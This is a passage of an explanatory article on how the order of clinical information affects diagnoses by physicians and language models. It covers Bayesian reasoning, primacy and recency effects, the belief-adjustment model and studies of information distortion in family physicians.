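# How the order of clinical information changes the diagnoses of language models and physicians

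## What an order effect in diagnosis is

An order effect is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which the same information is presented. In medicine, the judgment is usually a diagnosis or an estimate of a disease's probability, and the information includes the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory results and imaging. Psychologists already knew of order effects in other settings, such as jurors hearing the prosecution before or after the defence, and in the 1990s researchers began testing physicians for them. More recently, researchers have run similar tests on large language models, which physicians and patients now consult about symptoms.

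A 30-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a day of abdominal pain. The lower right side of his abdomen is tender when pressed, which points towards appendicitis, but his white-cell count, which tends to rise in appendicitis, is normal. One version of his record gives the tenderness first, and another gives the blood count first. Both versions contain the same sentences and describe the same patient. Should the order change the diagnosis that a physician or a language model reaches, and does it?

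### Why the sequence should not matter

The answer to "should they" is no, and the reason is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is simplest in terms of odds: the probability that the patient has the disease divided by the probability that he does not. A probability of 50% is odds of 1, and 75% is odds of 3. Each finding then has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the finding is in patients with the disease than in those without it. To update, multiply:

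posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio of finding A × likelihood ratio of finding B

Suppose that appendicitis has a probability of 50% before either finding is known, so the odds are 1. Suppose also that the tenderness has a likelihood ratio of 3 and the normal white-cell count has a likelihood ratio of 0.4 (both values are invented). If the tenderness comes first, the odds rise to 3, or 75%, and then fall to 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, or about 55%. If the blood count comes first, the odds fall to 0.4, or about 29%, and then rise to 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. Both orders give the same final probability, but the probabilities after one finding, 75% and 29%, are very different, which matters if a reader can answer before seeing both findings.

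Medical students learn that they can multiply the likelihood ratios of several tests and update the probability of a disease once. *Using likelihood ratios to analyze a series of tests*, a teaching page from the University of Nebraska Medical Center, gives the example of a patient with a 20% chance of coronary artery disease, a treadmill result with a likelihood ratio of 4.2 and an abnormal heart scan with a likelihood ratio of 11.8. Updating once with the product of the two ratios, 49.56, gives about 93%, the same as updating after each test.

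Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the findings are independent, meaning that once you know whether the patient has the disease, one finding doesn't help you predict the other. Real findings often fail that condition. Newman and Kohn (2018) point out in *Multiple tests and multivariable decision rules* that in a patient without appendicitis, a fever makes a high white-cell count more likely, because whatever else is causing the fever probably raises the count too. The later finding therefore adds less than its ratio suggests, which raises the question of whether the order matters after all.

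When two findings are dependent, their order still doesn't change the final probability, as long as the second update takes the first finding into account. Newman and Kohn reproduce data on 5,556 fetuses that show this. Two ultrasound signs point to trisomy 21 (Down syndrome): a thick layer of fluid at the back of the neck, with a likelihood ratio of 7.0, and an absent nasal bone, with a ratio of 27.8. Multiplying the ratios as if the signs were independent gives 194, but the actual ratio for fetuses with both signs is 68.8. From a starting probability of 6%, the first figure gives 92.5% and the second gives 81%. The correct ratio can also be reached one sign at a time, by calculating the second sign's ratio only among fetuses that have the first. Starting with the neck, the ratios are 7.0 and then about 9.9; starting with the nasal bone, they are 27.8 and then about 2.5. Apart from rounding,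 both pairs multiply to 68.8.

This holds for any pair of findings. The patients who have A and B are the same patients as those who have B and A, so for any disease H:

P(A and B | H) = P(B and A | H), and therefore P(H | A and B) = P(H | B and A)

That identity makes order effects difficult to explain with Bayesian models, as *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* (2012) notes before proposing a different kind of probability to describe human judgment. Even the mistaken figure of 194 is the same in both orders, so a reader can mishandle dependent findings and still show no order effect. When two sequences produce different probabilities, at least one must be wrong, but the difference alone doesn't show which.

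### When the sequence is itself information

The timing of clinical events still matters to diagnosis. A physician ought to interpret a fever that began before an operation differently from one that began after it. The order in which a clinician requested tests can also matter, because clinicians have reasons for the tests they choose.

*Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) shows how much those choices can reveal, using records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether the test was ordered was significantly associated with three-year survival, regardless of the result. For 118 of the 174 tests where the study compared the two, the timing of the order predicted survival more accurately than the result did. The study measured survival rather than diagnosis, but the mechanism carries over. Hospitals draw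 routine blood samples in the early morning, according to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine*, while a patient with alarming symptoms may get tests at any hour, so a blood test at 3 a.m. suggests that someone was concerned about the patient.

An experiment on order effects must change the order in which clinical information is presented without changing the order in which events happened. For example, a researcher can move the blood results above the examination if every date stays the same, but changing which symptom began first would change the case itself.

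Position on the page is a harder case because medical notes follow conventions that readers know. StatPearls (2024), a medical reference work, describes the common format. The note opens with the chief complaint (the patient's stated reason for seeking care) and the history of present illness (how the current symptoms began and developed). Past illnesses, family and social history, and medications usually follow. The note then gives vital signs and the physical examination, laboratory results and imaging, and ends with the clinician's assessment and plan. Within the assessment, clinicians list problems by importance and candidate diagnoses from most to least likely, so shuffling these lists destroys information.

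Some clinicians put the assessment and plan at the top of the note. StatPearls cites a study in which physicians looking up information for a chronic-disease visit worked faster and more accurately with notes arranged this way, although looking something up is a different task from working out a diagnosis. A reader used to the ordinary format who finds blood results at the top of a note might reasonably suspect that somebody thought them important, and a perfectly Bayesian reader could use that hint. Strictly, the invariance proof applies only to readers who have no reason to think the position of a finding means anything. In an experiment the hint is false, because the researcher chose the order, but participants may not know that. If they don't, it is less irrational for them to be influenced by the order, but the diagnosis still depends on something that has no bearing on the patient's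 illness.

### Primacy, recency and anchoring

Order effects come in two directions. In a primacy effect, earlier information weighs more on the final judgment. In a recency effect, later information weighs more. One way to make "weighs more" precise is to put an exponent on each likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = prior odds × (ratio of the earlier finding)^a × (ratio of the later finding)^b

An ideal reasoner gives both findings their full weight (a = b = 1). Primacy means that a is larger than b, and recency means that b is larger than a. Suppose a reader of the appendicitis case gives the earlier finding its full weight and the later one half (a = 1, b = 0.5). With the tenderness first, the odds of appendicitis are about 1.9, a probability of 65%. With the blood count first, the odds are about 0.7, or 41%, so the order alone changes whether the reader thinks appendicitis is more likely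 than not.

Early experiments with physicians found recency effects. In *Order of Information Affects Clinical Judgment*, Chapman, Bergus and Elstein (1996) gave family physicians a written case of a patient with a history of lung cancer, a new but temporary neurological disturbance, and a normal CT scan of the head. The candidate diagnoses were a brain tumour, which the cancer history makes more plausible, and a transient ischaemic attack, a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply. Physicians who read about the lung cancer at the end of the case gave the ischaemic attack a lower probability than those who read about the cancer at the beginning.

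In *Clinical reasoning about new symptoms despite preexisting disease*, Bergus, Chapman and colleagues (1995) gave two groups of physicians a case with the patient's past medical history at either the start or the end. Physicians who received it at the end gave it much more weight, and the two groups reached markedly different conclusions about the most likely diagnosis. In both groups, however, the largest source of error was the prior probability that physicians assigned to the disease, not the order of the information.

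Primacy is a pattern in the answers, and anchoring is a process that can cause it. Either can occur without the other, though people often use "anchoring" to mean primacy. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made the term famous in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), where it meant starting from an initial value and adjusting it, usually too little. In diagnosis, anchoring means adjusting an early judgment too little when later evidence arrives.

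Anchoring can occur without primacy. If the appendicitis reader under-adjusts equally to both findings, with a = b = 0.5, the answer is about 52% in either order, which is too close to the starting point of 50% but shows no order effect. The anchor may also lie outside the sequence. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* gives the example of patients whom physicians send home from the low-acuity part of an emergency department, though they would have admitted the same patients from the high-acuity part. The anchor there is the patient's location, which does not depend on the order of information in the note. Anchoring can even occur with recency. The belief-adjustment model of Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn is based on anchoring and adjustment, yet it predicts strong recency when the evidence is mixed, according to the summary by Ibrahim and Shehata (1993) in *INFORMATION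 SEQUENCE, RESPONSE MODE AND ASSET VALUATION JUDGMENT*.

Primacy can also occur without anchoring. People remember the items at the start of a list better than those in the middle, and what they learn early can limit the attention they pay to later information. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* treats these as separate effects. A language model doesn't have a human memory or attention span, so when early information in a record influences its answers more than later information, anchoring is a hypothesis about the cause that needs its own evidence.

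### Two ways to run the test

In full-prompt reordering, the model receives all the information at once, but in a different order. In sequential disclosure, the model receives the information in steps and may answer before the last step.

A language model receives its prompt, the text that the user supplies, as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It begins its answer after the last token, when the whole record is available to it. Order still affects how the model processes the record, because in most current models each token can draw only on the tokens before it (causal attention). The model therefore processes "tender abdomen" differently when the blood results come before it rather than after it. Full-prompt reordering tests whether this affects the diagnosis, and gives the model no opportunity to answer early.

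When findings are disclosed one at a time, a model can give a diagnosis before it has seen them all. After one finding, even a flawless Bayesian asked for a diagnosis would name appendicitis in one sequence, where its probability is 75%, and something else in the other, where the probability of appendicitis is 29%. Those answers differ because the information differs. The failure, if there is one, is premature commitment, which means giving a diagnosis before seeing the evidence needed for it. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (2026) presents cases turn by turn and varies when the laboratory result appears and whether the diagnostic question comes at the start or the end. If a model does worse there when the result comes early, it may have answered too soon, and it may still weigh the complete evidence correctly.

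Final answers can be compared even if some people also give judgments along the way, as long as everyone gives a final answer after seeing all the information. Chapman and colleagues asked some physicians for a judgment after each piece of information and others for a single judgment at the end. Both groups showed recency, meaning they gave more weight to the information they saw last.

Whichever design researchers use, they have to keep the set of facts fixed, because changing the facts can itself make a large difference. *From Hindsight to Foresight* (2026) measured the effects of order and content separately on 100 cases. Presenting one fixed set of facts in its chosen order rather than in reverse made a difference of 26.0 percentage points on the paper's diagnostic probes, while swapping in a different set of facts made a difference of 26.7 points. If the researchers had changed both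 the facts and their order at once, they could not have told how much each contributed.

### Three things to measure

Even in a clean test, a researcher could report three different outcomes: the change in average accuracy, the share of individual diagnoses that change, and the change in the probability that the reader states for a disease. These measures can give very different results. Here are six invented patients with inflammation of the appendix, the gallbladder (cholecystitis), the pancreas, or small pouches in the colon (diverticulitis).

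| Patient | Correct diagnosis | Answer, examination first | Answer, laboratory results first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Appendicitis | Appendicitis | Appendicitis |
| 2 | Appendicitis | Appendicitis | Diverticulitis |
| 3 | Pancreatitis | Pancreatitis | Cholecystitis |
| 4 | Cholecystitis | Pancreatitis | Cholecystitis |
| 5 | Diverticulitis | Appendicitis | Diverticulitis |
| 6 | Pancreatitis | Cholecystitis | Appendicitis |

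Accuracy is three out of six in both columns, so a study that reported only accuracy would find no order effect, even though five of the six patients got a different diagnosis. Patients 2 and 3 lost a correct diagnosis and patients 4 and 5 gained one, so these changes cancel out in the average. Patient 6 went from one wrong diagnosis to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. A change in accuracy therefore gives only the minimum share of diagnoses that changed. If accuracy drops by ten points, at least 10% of diagnoses changed, but the share could be much higher.

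Counting changed diagnoses can overstate the effect of order, because many language models generate words partly at random and can give different answers to the same prompt. Some of the five changes above might have happened without any reordering. To estimate how many, a researcher has to run the same order twice and subtract the rate at which the diagnosis changes between those runs.

Stated probabilities are the most sensitive of the three, since they can move without changing the leading diagnosis. The leading diagnosis can also change when the probabilities barely move, because a shift of two points is enough to swap two diseases that are nearly tied. In *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026), a sequential-disclosure test, reordering the early evidence changed 29.0% to 52.9% of final outcomes, depending on the model. Some of those changes came from models that had answered early,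 so the percentages mix order effects with premature commitment. Where researchers could compare stated probabilities after identical evidence, most models' probabilities had hardly moved.

Studies of physicians mostly rely on averages and stated probabilities because a physician who has read a case once will recognise it the next time. Researchers therefore give each order to a different group. *Clinical Diagnosis and the Order of Information* (Bergus, Chapman and colleagues, 1998) did this with 315 family physicians, whose average final probability estimates for the same patient differed by about eight percentage points between the two orders. Comparing groups can't show which physicians would have answered differently if they had read the case in the other order. A language model can read the same case in both orders with no memory of the first reading, so researchers can count the patients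 whose diagnosis changes.

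## Family physicians judging a possible urinary tract infection

The eight-point difference came from a short written case about a young woman who had recently begun to feel pain when urinating (acute dysuria). Bergus and colleagues (1998) sent the case to 400 randomly selected family physicians, and 315 (79%) returned usable answers. Every physician read the woman's chief complaint first. One randomly assigned group then read her history and physical examination before her laboratory results, and the other group read the laboratory results first. The history and examination supported a urinary tract infection, but the laboratory results did not. The physicians estimated the probability of an infection after each piece of information.

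The 1998 study reported the average estimates at the start and the end. *A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* adds the averages from the middle, rounded to whole percentages.

| Average estimate of infection | History and examination first | Laboratory results first |
|---|---|---|
| After the chief complaint | 67.4% | 67.8% |
| After the next piece of information | 78% | 44% |
| After everything | 50.9% | 59.1% |

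The two groups' initial estimates were almost the same (p = 0.85), so there is no sign that one group was more inclined to suspect infection to begin with. Their final estimates differed (p = 0.03), meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if order made no difference. If the p-value comes from an ordinary comparison of two averages, the 95% confidence interval for the gap is roughly 1 to 16 percentage points. The study is therefore reasonable evidence that order mattered, but it leaves the size of the effect very uncertain.

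### Why the result is recency

Each group's final judgment was closer to the information it had read last. Physicians who read the supportive history and examination first were less convinced of an infection than those who read them last. A primacy effect would have made the first group more convinced, because the early support would have counted for more.

The same findings halved the estimated odds of infection in the group that read the history first, but cut them by less than a third in the other group. In the history-first group, the average estimated probability of infection fell from 67.4% (odds of 2.07) to 50.9% (odds of 1.04), so all the evidence together had a likelihood ratio of about 0.50. In the other group, the odds fell from 2.11 to 1.44, a likelihood ratio of about 0.69.

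The middle row of the table lets us split those ratios into two steps:

| Implied likelihood ratio | When read first | When read last |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Laboratory results | 0.37 | 0.29 |

A ratio further from 1 is stronger evidence, so each item counted for more when it came last. The order also changed the product of the two ratios, which should be the same either way. A change in one ratio alone needn't be a mistake, because the correct ratio for a finding can depend on what the physician already knows, as with the two ultrasound signs for trisomy 21.

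These ratios all come from group averages, which can differ a lot from the ratios of individual physicians. For example, if two physicians both start at 50% and a finding moves one to 90% but leaves the other at 50%, their likelihood ratios are 9 and 1, which average 5. The group's average estimate, however, rises from 50% to 70%, a ratio of only 2.3. Bergus and colleagues compared the physicians' mean likelihood ratios and found that the group given the history and examination first gave them less weight than the other group did (p = 0.04). In the group averages, the weight of the laboratory results shifts more. The effect has the same direction in both analyses, but it is unclear which of the two items produced most of the gap.

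### Past illnesses, and a possible brain tumour

The 1998 case involved a familiar complaint in a young woman. Bergus and colleagues (1995) had started from a harder situation, in which a patient with an existing disease develops new and atypical symptoms. Previous research had compared physicians' judgments of such cases with a Bayesian analysis and concluded that the physicians largely ignored the past medical history.

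In the 1995 experiment, physicians gave this past history much less weight when it came at the start of the case than when it came at the end. Its position may therefore explain some of the neglect found in the earlier research. That would be a problem in ordinary practice, because clinical notes usually list past illnesses early.

The researchers asked the physicians for judgments at several points, including how accurate they thought a diagnostic test was, and traced the main error to the prior probability. Misjudging the test's accuracy or updating incorrectly on its result mattered less.

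Chapman and colleagues then tested whether the effect depends on asking for repeated judgments. They gave physicians a case of a possible brain tumour in a patient with past lung cancer. Recency appeared whether physicians gave a probability after each piece of information (step-by-step judgment) or only at the end (end-of-sequence judgment), and it appeared in both more and less experienced physicians.

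### The belief-adjustment model

Chapman and colleagues included both procedures because a well-known psychological theory makes opposite predictions for them. In the belief-adjustment model, which Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn set out in 1992, a person's current belief is an anchor, and each new item of evidence moves it up or down:

new belief = old belief + weight × (strength of the item − reference point)

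The model comes in two variants. The one that suits diagnosis is for judging whether a single claim is true, and *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (2021) describes it. Belief C runs from 0 to 1. The strength s of an item runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for evidence against the claim, and the reference point is zero. That leaves

C(new) = C(old) + w × s

where w = C(old) if the item counts against the claim, and w = 1 − C(old) if it counts in favour.

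These weights create a contrast effect. Adelman, Bresnick and colleagues write in *Information Order Effects on Expert Judgment* that the same piece of disconfirming information has a greater impact when the anchor is larger. It lowers a person's belief in a diagnosis more if they were nearly sure of it than if they already doubted it.

Take a physician who starts at 0.67 and reads one supportive item of strength 0.4 and one opposing item of strength −0.4 (invented values). With the supportive item first:

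0.67 + (0.33 × 0.4) = 0.80, then 0.80 − (0.80 × 0.4) = 0.48

With the opposing item first:

0.67 − (0.67 × 0.4) = 0.40, then 0.40 + (0.60 × 0.4) = 0.64

The order alone makes a difference of 16 percentage points, and the belief ends closer to the last item both times.

Order matters in the belief-adjustment model because the two items act on different quantities. The opposing item removes 40% of the belief, while the supportive item removes 40% of the doubt (one minus the belief). Under Bayes' rule, order has no effect because every item multiplies the same quantity, the odds. In the belief-adjustment model, the gap between the final beliefs under the two orders always equals the product of the two strengths, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, whatever the physician's initial belief.

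The model predicts no order effect for consistent evidence, as Ibrahim and Shehata note. Two supportive items, for example, shrink the doubt by the same total amount in either order. The product rule also implies that the gap should grow as the conflicting items become stronger. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) tested the model outside medicine and found that recency was larger when the conflicting items were further apart in value, as predicted. Recency persisted after training meant to help people understand the task.

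The dysuria case allows a rough check of the model against real physicians. Going by the averages of the group that read the history first, the history and examination had a strength of about 0.33 and the laboratory results about −0.35. With those values, the model predicts that the other group would average 44% after the laboratory results and 62% at the end. That group's actual averages were 44% and 59%. Bayes' rule, using the first group's likelihood ratios, gives 38% and 51%. The model comes much closer than Bayes' rule does, but two sets of averages from one case can't establish a psychological theory.

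### Where the model fails

For end-of-sequence judgment, the model instead assumes that the reader forms an anchor from the opening information and makes a single adjustment for everything that follows. If that adjustment is too small, the opening information dominates, so the model predicts primacy. Chapman and colleagues found recency and concluded that their results were inconsistent with the model.

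One way to save the model is to suppose that physicians revise their opinion as they read, whether or not anyone asks them to write it down. An experienced clinician who reads "history of lung cancer" at the end of a case presumably reacts to it immediately. The step-by-step arithmetic would then apply to both procedures. But researchers could no longer use the model to predict the direction of an order effect from the way they ask the question, and that prediction was one of the model's more interesting claims.

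*A quantum probability model of causal reasoning* describes a rival explanation that uses the mathematics of quantum theory without claiming that anything quantum happens in the brain. In this model, a physician thinks about the history from one point of view and the laboratory results from another, and can't hold both at once. The model represents belief as an arrow and each point of view as a different set of axes. Taking in a finding means projecting the arrow onto some of those axes. Projecting onto one set and then the other generally gives a different result from projecting in the reverse order, so the order of the information can change the physician's final belief.

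The quantum model can reproduce the dysuria averages, but so can other models with enough adjustable parameters. A better test came from an experiment in which 291 people judged a defendant's guilt after weak or strong cases from the prosecution and the defence, in either order. This produced eight conditions to fit instead of two, and the quantum model fitted them better than two older models with the same number of parameters. This result supports the model as a description of jurors' answers, but it doesn't show that physicians switch between incompatible points of view.

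Clinicians don't always give the most weight to what they read last. In *Primacy Effects in Clinical Judgments of Contingency* (Curley, Young and colleagues, 1988), medical and nursing trainees saw a series of cases and judged how two clinical variables were related. The earlier cases influenced them too much. The researchers attributed this to the trainees paying less attention to later cases and misremembering how often each combination had occurred. It isn't surprising that the family physicians' task gave a different result, because a physician with three blocks of information about one woman has much less to remember.

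The content of the last item may also matter. Adelman argued in *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing*, a talk about research with Patriot air-defence crews, that experienced people show primacy when they can explain the latest information away and recency when they can't. If that holds for medicine, a different urine result might have changed the direction of the effect. For example, after a convincing history, a physician could easily dismiss a result by blaming it on a badly collected sample. The dysuria study used one patient and one set of results, so it can't test this.

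### What the written cases leave open

All 315 physicians in the dysuria study had to state a probability after each piece of information. Most physicians don't work this way, and it could produce recency on its own. Someone who has just written "78%" and then reads an unfavourable laboratory result may feel pushed to write a noticeably different number. The end-of-sequence results from Chapman and colleagues suggest that this isn't the whole explanation, because those physicians wrote nothing down until the end and still showed recency. But they judged a different case, so the repeated reports could still have enlarged the effect in the dysuria study.

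On average, physicians gave the laboratory results less weight when those results came first. The finding therefore also can't be explained by physicians taking the unusual position of the laboratory results as a hint that they were important.

A more serious limitation is that the physicians judged written cases. In a clinic, a physician decides what to ask and which tests to order, and can question the patient again when a urine result doesn't fit the history. Physicians reading a written case can't do this, so they lose a natural way to correct an overreaction to the latest finding. But physicians also often read records, referral letters and summaries that somebody else has put in order, and the experiments resemble that work much more closely.

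### Whether eight points would change treatment

Both groups still thought on average that an infection was more likely than not, with final odds of 1.04 and 1.44. Whether this gap matters depends on how likely an infection must be for a physician to treat it. In a simple version of the decision, a physician should treat when the odds of infection are greater than the harm of treating a woman without an infection divided by the benefit of treating a woman with one. The order would therefore change the decision of a physician with these average estimates only if she judged the harm to be between 1.04 and 1.44 times the benefit. For a short course of antibiotics, most physicians would probably judge the harm to be well below the benefit and treat in both cases. Individual estimates varied, so the order could still have changed the decisions of some physicians who were close to their own threshold.

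Physicians may also decide by a rule that doesn't involve probability. *Management of Urinary Tract Infections in Adults*, an older review in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, advised a short course of antibiotics without a urine culture when a woman had typical symptoms and white cells in her urine. If white cells were absent, it advised a culture before treatment. A physician following that advice would do the same thing whichever finding she read first.

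Doctors' probability estimates can change substantially without changing their treatment choices. In *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments* (2007), doctors estimated the chance that a patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, after exposure to a low or a high irrelevant number. Their average estimates were 23% and 53%, a gap more than three times as large as in the dysuria study, but their treatment choices did not differ. The experiment varied an irrelevant number rather than the order of the findings, so it shows only that a change in stated probability is weak evidence of a change in care.

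Order does sometimes affect a medical choice. In *Presenting risks and benefits to patients*, Bergus, Levin and Elstein (2002) studied patients deciding whether to accept a treatment, rather than physicians making a diagnosis. For low-risk treatments, patients who learned about the risks after the benefits had a less favourable impression and were less likely to consent, which is again a recency effect. For high-risk treatments, the order made no difference.

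The most useful comparison for diagnosis itself comes from cardiology. In *The Effect of Information Presentation Order on Residents’ Diagnostic Accuracy* (2022), Tio, Carvalho Filho and colleagues tested 52 third-year cardiology residents in the Netherlands on 12 written cases of chest pain. The cases came from real emergency patients, and experienced cardiologists chose them because they were ambiguous. Seven patients had too little blood reaching the heart muscle, and five had other conditions, ranging from acid reflux to muscle pain. The residents gave one diagnosis after seeing either the history or the electrocardiogram (ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity), then a second after seeing both. Two cardiologists who didn't know which group a resident belonged to scored each answer as 1, 0.5 or 0.

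| Average accuracy score | ECG first | History first |
|---|---|---|
| After the first item | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| After both items | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The researchers had expected the residents who began with the ECG to do worse. They did, but only at the first diagnosis, when the two groups had seen different information. Once both groups had all the information, their scores were practically the same (p = 0.78). A resident who settled on a diagnosis after seeing only the ECG would have been much less accurate than one who went on to see the rest.

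This doesn't contradict the dysuria study. The spread of the residents' scores suggests that the final result is compatible with a true difference of about eight points on the accuracy scale. Average accuracy can also stay the same even if individual diagnoses and the probabilities behind them change.

The order did affect how long the residents spent on the ECG. Those who began with it spent 64 seconds on it, while those who already knew the history spent 40. Both groups spent about the same time on the history. The researchers suggest that the history brought a few relevant diagnoses to mind, which the residents could then check against the ECG, while the ECG alone left many diagnoses possible.

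## How a first hypothesis changes physicians' reading of later findings

An early hypothesis may help physicians interpret later findings faster, as with the cardiology residents, but it can also bias their interpretation. Psychologists call this bias information distortion. Someone who already leans towards an answer sees new information as supporting it more than they otherwise would. For example, a physician who suspects diabetes may take a symptom that is equally common in diabetes and depression as further evidence of diabetes.

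If a patient has either diabetes or depression, a symptom that is equally likely with both has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should leave the odds unchanged. A physician who distorts the finding to favor the leading diagnosis might treat the ratio as 1.1 when diabetes is ahead and as 0.9 when depression is ahead. Which diagnosis is ahead can depend on what the physician read first, so distortion is one way the order of information can affect the final diagnosis. In simple under-adjustment, by contrast, the physician understands the finding correctly but adjusts the odds too little.

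To measure distortion, researchers need to know how physicians would rate a finding if they did not already prefer a diagnosis. They ask a control group to rate the same findings in scrambled order, each attached to a different patient, so that the controls cannot form an impression of any one patient. The distortion score is the difference between a physician's rating and the control group's average. It is positive when the physician rates the finding as more favourable to their preferred diagnosis than the control group did. For example, if the controls rate a symptom at 0 (neutral) and a physician rates it two points towards diabetes, the score is +2 if the physician already preferred diabetes and −2 if they preferred depression.

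### A patient who blames a pulled muscle

The first of these studies had no control group, but it shows what distortion might look like in a consultation. In *Information search and information distortion in the diagnosis of an ambiguous presentation* (Kostopoulou, Mousoulis and Delaney, 2009), 84 family physicians read on a screen about a simulated patient, a 60-year-old former smoker with a week of intermittent chest pain. The pain began while he was lifting a washing machine, and he thought he had pulled a muscle. The physicians then asked for whatever else they wanted to know.

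Some of the answers suggested a heart problem: the patient's pain stopped when he rested, it was getting worse, and his father had had a heart attack at 65. Tender muscles between his ribs suggested an injury. The pain also came on when he gardened, but this was ambiguous because his arthritic knees allowed no other exertion. The researchers considered the evidence roughly balanced. They argued that a physician should act on the possibility of a heart problem even if a pulled muscle seemed more likely, because a heart problem could kill him.

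Forty-seven of the physicians (56%) diagnosed only a muscular problem, and 45 of those sent him home with anti-inflammatory medication. The researchers then interviewed 52 physicians, replaying the consultation and asking how they had interpreted each answer. They scored each interpretation against published evidence and a separate study of expert opinion. For each finding, the table shows how many of the physicians who had asked about it correctly took it as evidence of a heart problem.

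| Finding | Physicians who considered the heart | Physicians who settled on a muscle |
|---|---|---|
| Pain when gardening | 14 of 19 | 2 of 22 |
| Pain relieved by rest | 12 of 15 | 3 of 13 |
| Pain getting worse | 9 of 10 | 2 of 12 |
| Pain spreading to the right arm | 6 of 16 | 1 of 24 |

Physicians who had settled on a muscle injury could fit nearly every later finding to that diagnosis. One described gardening as "work at rest", too gentle to bring on heart pain. Others reasoned that the pain eased with rest because the patient had stopped using the injured muscle, or that a torn muscle can get worse before it gets better.

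These readings may have led physicians to the early idea of a pulled muscle, rather than resulting from it. Many physicians wrongly believed that pain in the right arm, as opposed to the left, counted against a heart problem, and someone with that belief might settle on a muscle because of the arm pain. The interviews also took place after the diagnosis, so some physicians may have been justifying a decision they had already made. Every physician received the same opening, so the study can't show what would have happened if the patient had mentioned the washing machine last.

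### Steering physicians towards one of two diagnoses

A stronger test creates the initial leaning experimentally. *Information Distortion in Physicians' Diagnostic Judgments* (Kostopoulou, Russo and colleagues, 2012) did this with 102 physicians and a control group of 36. Each physician read three cases: fatigue from diabetes or depression, breathlessness from chronic lung disease or heart failure, and chest pain from a muscle or the heart. A case opened with findings, called the steer, that strongly favoured one of its two diagnoses. Neutral findings followed, and after each one the physicians rated which diagnosis it favoured and updated their overall belief.

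The physicians distorted neutral findings towards the diagnosis they already preferred. In *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, Nurek and Kostopoulou (2016) recalculated the distortion for two of the three cases and got an average of 1.38 points on a 21-point scale (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.76). That is small for a single finding, but the distortions can add up over several neutral findings in a row. For each extra point of belief in the leading diagnosis, physicians distorted the next finding by a further 0.3 points. Across the full experiment, physicians with more than ten years in practice distorted findings less than their less experienced colleagues (1.04 points against 1.78).

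In the third case, three findings that opposed the steer came after the neutral ones. Fifty-six percent of the physicians who had initially accepted the steer still favoured it at the end of the 2012 experiment. Those who distorted more were more likely to stay with it (odds ratio 1.4, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.79).

The 56% looks like a primacy effect, but it leaves out the physicians who never accepted the steer, and the third case allows a fairer comparison. Nurek, Kostopoulou and Hagmayer (2014), in *Predecisional information distortion in physicians' diagnostic judgments*, used the same cases in two further studies and explain the design. The three findings that opposed the steer for one physician were the steer for another. All the physicians therefore read the same findings about the third patient, in different orders, and the evidence as a whole favoured neither diagnosis.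 Here is where they ended up:

| Diagnosis considered more likely at the end | 2012 experiment | 2014 studies |
|---|---|---|
| The one that the opening findings favoured | 49% | 34% |
| The one that the last findings favoured | 45% | 54% |
| Neither | 6% | 12% |

The physicians in the 2012 study split almost evenly, so there was no clear order effect in either direction. In the 2014 studies, 181 physicians read the cases and showed a recency effect, meaning that later information had more influence on their diagnoses. The split was 34% to 54%, and one at least that uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if order made no difference. These physicians also distorted information in favour of whichever diagnosis was ahead, so distortion and recency can evidently occur in the same people judging the same patient.

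The 2014 studies also measured distortion against the trailing diagnosis separately from distortion in favor of the leading one, by having physicians rate each finding's support for each diagnosis on a separate 11-point scale. In the first study, physicians underrated support for the trailing diagnosis by an average of 0.89 points and overrated support for the leading diagnosis by only 0.20, which was not clearly different from zero. The second study compared physicians with their own ratings from a month earlier or later and got similar results, so differences in medical knowledge between the groups probably don't explain the distortion.

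The separate scales were the only change in method from 2012, and Nurek and colleagues suspect that this change explains why more physicians abandoned the diagnosis they were first steered towards. Having to rate the support for the rival diagnosis may have made that support harder to dismiss. Nurek and Kostopoulou later asked 50 physicians to think aloud while using one type of scale or the other. Those with separate scales said more often that a finding did not support a diagnosis, both for the trailing diagnosis (26% of findings, against 7%) and for the leading one (14% against 3%). The way researchers ask for a rating therefore seems to change the reasoning they are trying to measure.

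### First impressions that physicians form themselves

Outside such experiments, physicians form their first hypothesis themselves. In *The Role of Physicians' First Impressions in the Diagnosis of Possible Cancers*, Kostopoulou, Sirota and colleagues recorded what 90 British family physicians said after reading a short description of a patient with constipation, a cough or back pain. Cancer was possible in every case, but none of the patients had an obvious warning sign such as coughing up blood. Physicians who mentioned cancer before asking any questions included it in their diagnosis in 62% of consultations, compared with 25% when they hadn't mentioned it. They also asked more questions relevant to cancer, which accounted for 29% of the link between the first impression and the diagnosis.

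*The Role of Predecisional Information Distortion in Misdiagnosis* (Nurek, Kostopoulou and Vadillo, 2016) found a similar link among 148 family physicians who had to choose between a common, harmless condition and a rare, serious one. Their first choice strongly predicted their last (odds ratio 4.78), and distortion statistically accounted for the whole relationship. Of the physicians who ended with the harmless diagnosis, 70% did not refer the patient to a specialist, compared with 3% of those who ended with the serious one.

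These links show that first opinions tend to persist, which is a weaker claim than primacy, the tendency to give early information too much weight. Suppose two physicians put the probability of cancer at 40% and 10%, and both then see findings with a combined likelihood ratio of 2. If they update perfectly, they end at 57% and 18%. The first is still much more likely to diagnose cancer, though neither has given early information too much weight. To show primacy, researchers would have to change the order of the findings, and neither study did.

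### Heart failure in the triage note

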